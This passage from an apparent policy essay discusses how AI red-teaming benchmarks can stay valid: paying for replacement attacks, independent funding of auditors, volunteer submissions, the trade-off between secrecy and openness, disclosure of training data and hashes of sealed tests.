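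Replacing retired attacks gets more expensive as models improve. At an assumed $50 an hour, the 1,736 hours that produced one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production filters would cost about $87,000. The developer benefits from training on the retired attack, so it seems fair for it to pay for the new one. But if it also chooses who writes the replacement, it gains influence over its next test.

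Brundage and colleagues want the field to explore ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Developers could pay a fixed fee into a common fund before anyone knows the results, and an outside body could use it to commission attacks as test material. MLCommons already works partly this way. Companies sponsor AILuminate, but MLCommons chooses the prompt suppliers and forbids them by contract from licensing the same data to several customers. Sponsors could still withdraw if they disliked their grades, so long-term commitments would be safer.

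Volunteers could supply some replacement test items more cheaply. Yu and colleagues propose websites where people submit red-teaming discoveries, reviewers check them, and contributors are credited when a new version of the benchmark includes their discoveries. This would work best for failures that are easy to find, because few people will spend 30 hours on an attack just for credit. A submission is also useless as a secret test item if its author has already posted it online.

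### Secrecy and openness

Keeping replacements secret protects the test but makes it harder for others to check. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), joint guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends some secrecy and some checking. Keeping a benchmark's questions or answers private reduces the risk that models have trained on them. The guidance also tells assessors to inspect test items where possible, and to consider whether others have reported results on the same benchmark, since those results help validate new ones. Both checks are easier when the benchmark is public.

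The guidance covers automated tests, mostly of what models can do, and explicitly excludes red teaming. The dilemma is more serious in red teaming, because a published jailbreak can help attackers as well as spoil a test. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal from Canada's AI safety institute, a member of the same network. The institute argues for as much transparency as possible about a test's purpose and method, but "selective disclosure" of jailbreak techniques and of dangerous material about weapons or cyberattacks.

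This is a sensible division, but keeping the prompts themselves secret makes it harder for outsiders to check their quality. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many supposedly harmful requests in one study were harmless, which they could show only because the study's prompts were public. As a compromise, AILuminate releases a tenth of its practice set. Because the practice and official prompts come from the same pool, readers can judge the quality of the secret ones from this sample. A benchmark could also publish its less dangerous prompts when it retires them, so that outsiders can check old results without spoiling new tests.

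Developers can publish a record of what they trained on. It could name the public datasets, red-teaming exercises and attack methods used in training, with dates, without including the attacks themselves. Without this record, an outside researcher may test a model with attacks it has already learned to resist and report that it is safe. A related safeguard listed by Ghosh and colleagues is to make developers disclose how they tried to raise their scores, including any training on the sample prompts.

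Publishing even this much detail could help an attacker, who would look for methods missing from the list. A complete record is also hard to produce, because developers turn one finding into thousands of variations, and a researcher needs to know about those as well as the original. Outsiders can't tell from the published list alone whether something is missing, so an assessor would have to compare the list with the company's training records.

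Before the final round of training, a developer can publish a cryptographic hash of its sealed test without revealing any prompts. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. An assessor who later receives the file can use the hash to confirm that the developer didn't swap hard attacks for easy ones after seeing the results, but not to tell whether anyone trained on the attacks.
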